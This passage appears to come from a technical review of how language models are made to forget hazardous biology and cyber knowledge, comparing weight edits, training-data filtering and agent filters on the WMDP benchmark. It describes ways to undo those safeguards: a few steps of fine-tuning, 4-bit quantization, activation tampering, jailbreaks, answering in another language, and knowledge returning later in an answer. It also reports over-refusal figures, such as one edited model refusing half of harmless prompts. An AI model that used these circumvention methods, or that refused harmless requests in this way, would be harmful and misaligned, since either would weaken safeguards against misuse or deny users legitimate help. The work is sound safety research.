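RMU lowers cyber scores when developers train it on cyber text. In the published WMDP paper, it lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 28.2 percent. In the paper's first release, Li and colleagues reported 24.9 percent for Zephyr-7B and 29.2 percent for Yi-34B with CUT, RMU's close predecessor. Sanyal and Mandal's ALU table lists 28.4 percent for Llama-3 8B with RMU, although other rows of that table look unreliable. If Cai and colleagues had used an RMU model trained on both subjects, AegisLLM's 24-point lead in cyber would probably have shrunk to a few points.

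The mismatch also distorts the ranking of the edited models. ELM scored 33.1 percent in cyber and TAR scored 39.1 percent, well below the unedited model, though neither method was aimed at cyber. In a comparison of biology edits, these drops are side effects. A reader who treats low cyber scores as success will rank ELM above RMU because ELM did more unintended damage to cyber knowledge.

The fair comparison is on biology, where AegisLLM's lead over RMU is small. Its score of 25.4 percent is 2.9 points below RMU's 28.3, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Even this lead may depend on who ran the test. The next table compares the scores in the AegisLLM paper with those Che and colleagues had reported for the same editing methods, all in percent.

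| Method | Biology, AegisLLM paper | Biology, original study | MMLU, AegisLLM paper | MMLU, original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70 | 63.1 | 64 |
| RMU | 28.3 | 26 | 57.5 | 59 |
| RMU with extra attack training | 31.7 | 32 | 57.2 | 60 |
| Gradient difference | 32.1 | 25 | 54.8 | 52 |
| ELM | 29.9 | 24 | 55.5 | 59 |
| TAR | 27.7 | 28 | 48.2 | 54 |
| AegisLLM | 25.4 | not tested | 58.4 | not tested |

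By the original figures, RMU and ELM are level with AegisLLM on both tests. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of each model during training and reported the one that best balanced forgetting and general ability. That selection favours the edits, and Cai and colleagues may have tested different versions. AegisLLM and the best biology edits seem about equal on this measure.

### How close each method came to the test

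Both approaches had prior exposure to WMDP. AegisLLM's topic list came from the benchmark, and its developers tuned the prompt on 50 WMDP questions. Those questions are only 1.4 percent of the benchmark, so memorizing them would barely change the score. The bigger worry is that tuning on them showed the orchestrator how WMDP questions differ from MMLU questions.

With Llama-3-8B, tuning added 30 percentage points to a flag rate of 67.1 percent in cyber and 11.5 points to a rate of 87.6 percent in biology. Dangerous questions from other sources wouldn't necessarily resemble the tuning examples, so the rates before tuning may be better guides to how often the system would flag them. Those rates could still be too high, because even the untuned prompt contained WMDP's own list of topics.

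RMU had a different advantage, because its biology forget set included papers that the question writers had used. Li and colleagues wanted a method that generalises from limited samples to a whole area of knowledge, so they did not train RMU on the questions. But removing the contents of the source papers is easier than removing everything that other question writers might ask about.

The natural check would be to edit a model using the papers behind half of the questions and test it on the other half. Outside researchers can't easily do this because the biology forget set has 24,453 papers and, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*, the benchmark's creators don't say which paper each question came from. The best substitute is the synthetic textbook that Zhu and colleagues generated from little more than the name of the subject. With RMU, the textbook worked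 as well as the expert papers on Mistral-7B-Instruct but much less well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so access to the right papers evidently matters a lot for some models.

The editing study *EvoMU* uses the WMDP biology questions as the forget set and then measures forgetting by the drop in accuracy on those same questions. A model could do well on that measure by learning to avoid particular answers, so the result is weak evidence about how it would answer questions outside the benchmark.

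AegisLLM's exposure was more direct than RMU's, since it was given labelled questions in the format of the test. Because of their exposure, AegisLLM's score may overstate how reliably it recognises a dangerous question, and RMU's may overstate how much of the subject it has disabled.

### What the cyber texts could have taught

If an edit lowers the WMDP score by removing what is in its forget set, the forget set has to contain the knowledge being tested. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SHRED* by searching each subject's forget set for the longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cyber questions.

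They then read the first five cyber matches. In four of them, the question and the document shared a common word but were otherwise unrelated. Only one document contained information that would help answer the question. From this they estimate that a model could have learned the answers to between 10 and 15 percent of the cyber questions from the forget set.

Five questions are far too few for such an estimate. One match in five questions would give about 9 percent of the benchmark, but a sample this small is compatible with a true share of matches anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. Word matching can also miss a document that explains the same fact in different words. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults in the benchmark, because their editing method lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score by only three to five points. They concluded that WMDP lay outside the method's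 intended scope.

Hu and colleagues' main point holds despite these objections. Some of the cyber questions test the skill of reading code, which deleting documents about hacking wouldn't remove. They argue that RMU's much larger drop comes from disrupting reasoning about the whole field, including questions that the forget set never covered. On this view, a very low cyber score can mean either that an edit removed the knowledge or that it did wider damage. ELM's cyber score fell after a biology edit, which looks like damage of this kind.

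### Answering without the question

The biology questions have a different flaw, because a model can answer many of them without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, well above the 31 to 34 percent that Li and colleagues' RMU-edited models scored.

They also showed three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. Although newer models may have seen the public benchmark during training, this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Llama 3.3 did best and its reported knowledge ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024.

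All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. Removing those 405 leaves a stricter test of 868 questions, called WMDP-Bio Robust.

A second version hides the options. The testers give the model only the question and calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers. For answer $k$, with $L_k$ tokens, the score is

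$$s_k = \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k} \log p(y_{k,t} \mid x, y_{k,<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of the answer and $y_{k,<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $L_k$ keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. This *cloze* version has 1,076 questions, because 197 of the originals make no sense without the options (those with an answer such as "all of the above", for instance). The model can no longer compare the options, while random choice still scores 25 percent.

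O'Brien and colleagues wanted these tests for models that they had trained from the beginning without most of the dangerous biology. For both filtered models, they removed documents containing two or more suspect terms from the main body of pretraining text. The models differ only in a shorter final stage of training, where one had the same strict filter and the other lost only documents that a classifier also judged dangerous. These models are the closest thing in the WMDP literature to a system that never learned the facts. Their scores on the original multiple-choice format, in percent, were:

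| Training data | All biology questions | The 405 giveaway questions | The 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Less strictly filtered | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

So a model that had read very little of this material still scored about 40 percent. By definition, a successfully edited model should match one that never saw the forget set. If that model would score 40 percent, an edit that lowers the score to 26 percent has gone too far, and the most natural explanation is that it has disrupted the model's processing of the topic.

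The argument has some gaps. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model isn't Llama-3-8B, and nobody has retrained Llama-3-8B without the forget set to see what it would score. Some dangerous material probably also got through the data filter, and knowing ordinary biology helps with many of the questions. But their own experiments show a similar pattern, in which the method that seemed to leave less knowledge depended on the question format. Representation rerouting, applied to a model trained on unfiltered data, gave lower scores than data filtering in the multiple-choice format. Data filtering gave lower scores in the cloze format, where it reached chance level.

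O'Brien and colleagues call the 405 "shortcut questions", which is also slightly misleading. Strict data filtering lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the other questions. If they required only test-taking tricks, removing biology papers from the training data shouldn't have made so much difference. A model that knows some virology can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question, so the stricter test probably excludes some questions that measure real knowledge.

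The original WMDP benchmark favors filters over careful edits to the weights, because some correct answers can be guessed from cues such as unusual length. A filter that answers flagged questions with a random letter can't use these cues, so it averages 25 percent on those questions. A model edited to remove only the hazardous knowledge could still read and compare the options, and might score well above that. The difference could easily exceed AegisLLM's 2.9-point lead over RMU in biology.

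The cloze version also does not settle the comparison between agent filters and weight edits, because it requires the probability of each hidden answer and an agent system returns finished text. Testers could read those probabilities from the responder, but that would test the model without its filter. A fair comparison would need to use written answers and judge what hazardous knowledge each one reveals.

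### Harder tests than WMDP

WMDP's biology questions may also have become too easy to reveal differences between capable models. Without any editing, GPT-4, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B all scored between 82 and 83 percent. Three such different models are unlikely to know equal amounts of dangerous biology. More likely, most of the questions they still miss are ambiguous or very obscure.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that their results concern factual knowledge about biological risk, and that real misuse may also require interpreting images or using software tools. They point to two kinds of test that go beyond WMDP. Götting and colleagues published a harder multiple-choice test in 2025 that includes images, and Mouton and colleagues ran red-team exercises in 2023, in which people play attackers.

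Adding images to a test makes it harder to pass on memorised text alone. But if the test is still multiple-choice and a filter answers flagged questions at random, the score will follow the same formula as before, and a system with a high enough flag rate will score about 25 percent however capable the model behind it is. Red-team exercises are a more direct test because they can record whether a person got any useful help, but they cost far more to run and are harder to repeat on dozens of models.

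### Whether output is all that matters

Supporters of filters can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that API users see only the answers, whatever knowledge remains in the model. Li and colleagues justify their use of accuracy similarly, arguing that an attacker with API access gets the model's output tokens and logits but can't see its activations. They add that accuracy cannot show whether the knowledge has been fully removed, so they also trained probes.

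This reply supports filtering as a method, but it doesn't make the WMDP score good evidence for a particular filter. If output is what matters, the test should examine the output an attacker would receive. Attackers have little reason to send four-choice questions. They ask for explanations in their own words, over several turns. AegisLLM's random letter shows that the orchestrator recognised the question, but not what explanation an attacker would get. Its flag rates are more informative than its accuracy, and they would be more informative still if they were measured on questions unlike those covered by the topic list or the tuning examples.

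The same reply also supports weight editing. If only the output counts, scrambling the model's activations is as good as removing the knowledge, as long as no prompt can get around the scrambling. The difference matters once an attacker can change the model itself.

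## When someone else holds the weights

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run the model without the owner's filters. An edit to the weights remains in the copy, so it still makes the removed knowledge harder to get. But the same person can train the model further, so the protection depends on how much training is needed to undo the edit. An owner who keeps the unedited original for approved users must guard that copy too.

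### Eight editing methods under tampering

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight came from each of eight methods, and the last was a TAR model that its developers had released. They ran eleven tests that tried to recover the biology knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six were tampering tests, which changed the model's activations or weights.

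The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods. All columns are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

| Model | Biology before tampering | Biology after the strongest tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
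| TAR | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Tampering completely reversed ELM's effect on the biology score and nearly reversed that of representation rerouting. About 30 percent of RMU's original reduction remained. For the four methods not shown, scores rose from between 25 and 32 percent to between 64 and 67 percent.

These recoveries took very little training. No fine-tuning test ran for more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points.

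TAR held up much better, as its developers intended. Che and colleagues write that only one of nine fine-tuning tests raised its score by more than ten points, although their summary table shows a maximum rise of eight. But the model could barely hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2, and Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable for that reason. A model this impaired is of little use to attackers or legitimate users.

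All of these results come from one base model and one subject. The scores after tampering are also lower bounds, since longer or better-chosen training might have recovered more knowledge from the models treated with RMU or TAR.

### Why fast recovery points to suppression

Fine-tuning raised the biology score by more than 30 points for every edit that had left the model usable. On a benchmark of 1,273 questions, that is about 380 more correct answers after training on at most 128 examples. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the model that many separate facts. The facts were probably still in the weights, and a small adjustment was enough for the model to use them again.

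Another possible explanation is that the examples contained some of the answers. The edited models also started from artificially low scores, well below the roughly 40 percent that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reached. If an edit disrupts everything related to the topic, part of the recovery may be the model regaining its ability to read and compare the options. That could explain a rise from 26 to about 40 percent, but hardly one to 66 or 71.

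A third possibility is that the model relearned quickly because it still knew the rest of biology. Someone who has completely forgotten one branch of a science may still relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same training to a model that knows the surrounding subject but never learned the material. If that model also caught up within 16 steps, fast recovery would not be evidence of suppression. Nobody has trained such a version of Llama-3-8B. The filtered models are the nearest substitute, and they recovered far more slowly.

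In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison with much smaller models. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, including on Korean text. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

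They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It behaved like the other imitator but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

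An edited model can match the outputs of a model that was never trained on the forget set and still contain knowledge from that set in its weights.

Researchers have also restored knowledge to edited models by training them on text unrelated to the forgotten subject, so a user adapting a model for another purpose might undo an edit by accident.

### When rounding undoes an edit

Some edits fail without any further training. Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, can be enough to undo them, and people routinely use it to run large models on limited hardware. With $N$ bits per weight there are $2^N$ possible values, so 4-bit storage allows 16 and 8-bit storage allows 256. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the rounding of a weight $w$ as

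$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group.

In their example the largest weight is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter. With 4 bits the gap is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If an edit moves a weight from 3 to 5, rounding erases the change. With 8 bits the gap is about 1.56, so the original weight becomes 3.1 and the edited one 4.7, and the edit survives.

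Rounding the weights can undo an edit because designers keep the changes small to protect the rest of the model. As *QUAIL* (2026) explains, a weight that changes by less than half the gap between adjacent rounded values has a good chance of rounding to the same value as before. If that happens to enough weights, the edited model is almost the same as the original after rounding.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient-based edits meant to remove BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels from language models. With methods that also tried to preserve general ability, the edited models retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits, a form of quantization. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. In one case, the edit cut the overlap between the model's continuations and the text of the novels from 99.8 to 13.0.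 Rounding to 4 bits brought the overlap back up to 75.6, not far below the 85.3 of the original model rounded in the same way.

Plain gradient ascent, which has no retain set, held up better under rounding, but only because it had already destroyed the model's general usefulness. Zhang and colleagues also tried larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material. With one edit, this reduced the overlap after 4-bit rounding from 17.9 to zero. But even before rounding, the larger changes lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

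These results are about memorized text rather than hazardous knowledge, and quantization does not undo every edit. *KUDA* (2026) describes an editing method whose WMDP results stayed about the same after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although 4-bit quantization reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Before releasing an edited model, a developer can easily check for the problem by testing the quantized versions that people are likely to run.

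### Keeping the knowledge out during training

A developer can avoid these problems by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model during training. An attacker then has no hidden knowledge to recover, so they have to find suitable texts, which may be difficult, and train the model on enough of them to teach it the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they used Llama 3.3 70B to list suspect terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple search for these terms cleared more than 90% of the documents.

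The strict filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training collection and 9.36 percent of those in the final stage. The less strict filter removed 4.96 percent of the documents in the final stage. Both models trained on slightly more of the remaining text to make up the difference.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors and used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

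They then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this at least ten times longer than models edited with representation rerouting or a variant of it with extra attack training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid both edits but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The 10,000 steps are the length of the test, not the point at which the protection failed, and the models may have learned something along the way. The test took about 17 hours on two processors, which is long for an academic experiment but would not stop a well-funded group. O'Brien and colleagues caution that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge. When they altered the filtered models' activations instead of their weights, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice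 questions, though not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that altering the activations taught the models to exploit cues in the answer options.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology. Their models handle only text, were not trained as chat assistants, and are less capable than other open models of their size. A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering also seems to suit specific scientific facts better than general tendencies, since other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

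Adding false information about biological threats to the filtered training data worked less well than O'Brien and colleagues expected. They had another model rewrite scientific papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that the biology-themed text helped the models guess the answers. Combining data filtering with representation rerouting worked better, protecting the models against a wider range of attacks than either method did alone.

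The main drawback of data filtering is that it has to happen before training. It can't remove knowledge from open models that people have already downloaded, and a developer who later discovers a gap in the filter has to train the model again. Filtering also removes a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, whose own method is described below, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98 percent of hazardous documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

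Removing passages rather than whole documents keeps more of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. A classifier marked individual medical tokens, and the training program either ignored the model's prediction errors on those tokens or hid the tokens from the model.

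The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model trained with hidden tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as an edited model. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger, which is encouraging because developers now release much larger models than these.

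Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered one. This is evidence against the common worry that data filtering may leave a model knowing too little about a dangerous subject to recognise a question it should refuse.

### Knowledge in removable weights

Data filtering depends on labels, and no one can check billions of documents by hand. If the filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it like any other text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage from such mistakes with SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). This method confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

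Before training, the developer reserves some of the weights in every layer for the hazardous subject. The training program then treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled hazardous, the whole model makes the predictions, but the program updates only the reserved weights.
- On text labelled harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
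- On text with no reliable label, it trains the whole model as usual.

The method could fail on unlabelled hazardous text, which can change any weight. In practice, such text mostly changed the weights reserved for hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues think this is because labelled examples first concentrate the subject in those weights, and similar text then reinforces the pattern.

One experiment measured how much knowledge leaked into the other weights by training a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less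 leaked as the models got larger.

In a more realistic test, a model of 254 million parameters was trained on English Wikipedia and biology was removed. The table shows how much fine-tuning each version needed to predict biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 |
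| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

SGTM and strict data filtering both took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU. But SGTM kept more of the neighbouring knowledge than strict filtering did, because the model could still learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Compared with filtering out only the biology articles, SGTM removed more biology but kept slightly less knowledge of those related subjects.

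SGTM makes training less efficient. Shilov and colleagues put the extra computing power at 5 percent in one part of their paper and 6 percent in another. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works at a useful scale. Their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured how well each model predicted text rather than how well it answered questions. Biology also made up about 4 percent of the training data, probably a larger share than truly hazardous material would.

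Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the general part of the layer, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on.

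In the main test, a model of 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module gave nearly the same result as training a model without that subject. This took one training run instead of five, and a fifth of the compute.

Their tests also show that a model can infer a lot about a missing subject from related text. In an experiment with children's stories, removing the stories about deadlines left the model as good at predicting such stories as an ordinary model that was 61 percent of the way through its training. Data filtering did no better, at 65 percent.

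Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, and much better than editing did. But they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They say this models a limited attacker, and they expect more training to restore some of the knowledge, as it would with filtered data.

With both SGTM and GRAM, an owner can give approved researchers the complete model and everyone else a reduced one. An owner who publishes the weights has to delete the restricted parts first, since anyone could otherwise switch them back on. For the same reason, neither method offers much protection if someone steals the complete model.

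### Copying an edited model into fresh weights

All these methods require a developer to plan ahead. *Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, might also help when a model has already learned the hazardous material. Laboratories already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

Lee and colleagues' language experiment suggests why distillation could help. An edited model still has the targeted knowledge in its weights but no longer shows it in its outputs. A new network trained only on those outputs should pick up the general abilities without that knowledge. When Lee's team distilled edited models into networks with random starting weights, the copies resisted relearning much better than the edited models, and some resisted it almost as well as models trained on filtered data.

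This works only as well as the edit it starts from. In the arithmetic test, RMU had left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8 percent on those it should lose. Another editing method, which trained the model to spread its predictions evenly, left it with 80 and 1.3 percent. The copy made from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the copy made from the other edited model.

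Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the edited model to replace. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts over from random weights. More damage made relearning harder but repair more expensive.

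At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power and labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. However, those figures come from the small language and arithmetic tests.

On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. These settings shrink every weight by a quarter and add no noise, so the procedure was far from copying the model into a fresh network. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity. But the average MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability.

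Lee and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training. They expect a developer with more computing power and the original data to do better. That is plausible, but it is still unknown whether full distillation would work as well on WMDP as it did on Korean.

### Suppressing the subject throughout training

The most recent of these methods uses the documents that a data filter throws away. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of its training data, measured in tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting text from the most medical twentieth. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model, but here the model had the rest of its training to recover from each step.

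They measured how many million tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's predictions of such papers up to the level of an unfiltered model:

| Model size | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
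| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With DETER, the smallest model needed three times as much relearning as with document filtering, and the largest needed 20 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and stricter token filtering for the largest model, so its results are not exactly comparable with the others. DETER hardly worsened general text prediction. The largest model did lose some ordinary biology knowledge, a little more than with document filtering alone but less than with token filtering or RMU.

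Even so, 2.09 million tokens is not much text, perhaps fifteen novels. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on almost 150 times as much. But the two tests measured different things, so this does not show that DETER is the weaker method. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and part of that improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models and tested them on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering but had lost its lead over token filtering by the end.

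### What developers of open models do

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It is hard to tell how much protection this provides, because O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no such statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. Tests by the developers would help, but developers have not always run them. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reports on its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering tests before it released the weights.

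Developers of open biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this filtering resists fine-tuning in such models. The paper sets out to test this by training protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measuring how much computing power it takes to restore the missing ability.

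## When users can only send questions

If the owner keeps the weights private, outsiders can't switch off a filter. They also can't retrain or quantize the model, so they lose the most effective ways of undoing an edit. But both defences still have to withstand people more hostile than the "honest but curious" user in Thaker and colleagues' tests. Someone who wants a weapon can reword a refused question or send it again, and may need to succeed only once.

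### Known attacks on the agent systems

Cai and colleagues tested AegisLLM on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests and known jailbreaks. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gives. They also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, to count needless refusals. The table shows some of their results with Llama-3-8B. The last two columns are percentages, and the remaining PHTest prompts got evasive or partial answers.

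| Defence | StrongREJECT harm score | Harmless prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8 | 7.1 |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2 | 13.9 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.022 | 40.3 | 50.9 |
| Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 32.6 | 55.7 |

Llama Guard 3 is a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, and Self-Reminders adds a warning to the user's prompt. Circuit Breaker, also called representation rerouting, is the weight edit by Zou and colleagues. The edited model gave less help with harmful requests than AegisLLM did, but it refused half of the harmless prompts. Zou and colleagues had seen hardly any change in MT-Bench scores after this edit, but few MT-Bench questions sound dangerous, so that test would not detect such refusals.

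AegisLLM achieved a good result, halving the harm score with almost no downside for harmless users. But the undefended model's score was already low, and the attacks came from a fixed collection that nobody had designed to defeat AegisLLM. Cai and colleagues had also tuned the orchestrator and the evaluator on 50 prompts from each benchmark.

A harder test used only the 15 attacks that had worked best against the undefended model. After tuning on examples of five of them, AegisLLM refused 60.7 percent of the prompts. Even with examples of all 15, it refused only 73.0 percent, and false refusals on PHTest rose from 8.7 to 10.3 percent. Some of the answers it let through may have been useless, but an attacker could try again.

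Sanyal and Mandal tested ALU, the agent system that rewrites answers, against several kinds of evasive prompt. The forbidden subjects were Harry Potter characters rather than hazardous knowledge. GPT-4o scored the answers, and higher scores mean better protection. "Simple filter" refers to the kind of defence that Thaker and colleagues proposed.

| Type of prompt | Simple filter, GPT-4o | ALU, GPT-4o | Simple filter, Llama-3.2 3B | ALU, Llama-3.2 3B |
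|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 8.1 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Indirect question | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Another language | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Very long jailbreak | 6.3 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

ALU did better in every case, and its lead was largest on questions that didn't name the character. Sanyal and Mandal attribute its lower jailbreak scores to answers such as "I don't know", which reveal nothing but are less useful. They blame the drop in other languages on the small Llama model's limited language skills. That may be right, but the operator still has a weak point because an attacker can choose the language.

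The scores are not very independent, because GPT-4o gave them after serving as ALU's critic and selecting the answers it considered safe. The subject matter is a bigger limitation. ALU's agents could recognise a fictional character from indirect clues, but in the chemistry tests they had trouble telling forbidden material from ordinary facts about sulphur.

### Knowledge that returns later in the answer

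A method that steers the model's activations can succeed at the start of an answer and fail a few sentences later, because the model computes new activations for every token. *ST2U* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls this *re-entry*. In the paper's example, the answer begins with a safe general explanation, then returns to the restricted topic and supplies the details. A multiple-choice test can't detect this because the answer ends after one letter.

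Their own method, ST2U, keeps a record of its earlier corrections. Before anyone uses the system, the developers collect activations from texts containing the restricted knowledge and from versions with the details taken out. ST2U reduces each activation to 32 numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, and scores its risk as

$$s(\mathbf{z}) = \log d_F(\mathbf{z}) - \log d_S(\mathbf{z})$$

where $d_F$ and $d_S$ measure how common such values are in the restricted and the cleaned texts. Values that are four times as common in the restricted texts score $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the score exceeds a threshold, ST2U shifts the activation towards the safe side and updates its memory. The new memory is a share $\gamma$ of the old one plus a share $1-\gamma$ of the latest correction's direction, which counts for more when the violation was larger. A higher $\gamma$ makes the memory fade more slowly. With $\gamma =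 0.9$, a correction at full strength adds 0.1 in its direction, and about 0.035 of that remains after ten harmless tokens. The memory influences the direction of later corrections.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on WMDP and on RWKU, a benchmark about real-world people and things. Restricted knowledge returned in 13.8 to 19.8 percent of answers with ST2U, and in 30.4 to 59.1 percent with other run-time methods. When they removed the memory from ST2U, the rate on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 13.8 to 37.5 percent. The same model's other WMDP results, in percent, include two weight edits, RMU and Attention-Shifting:

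| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | Written answers revealing restricted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
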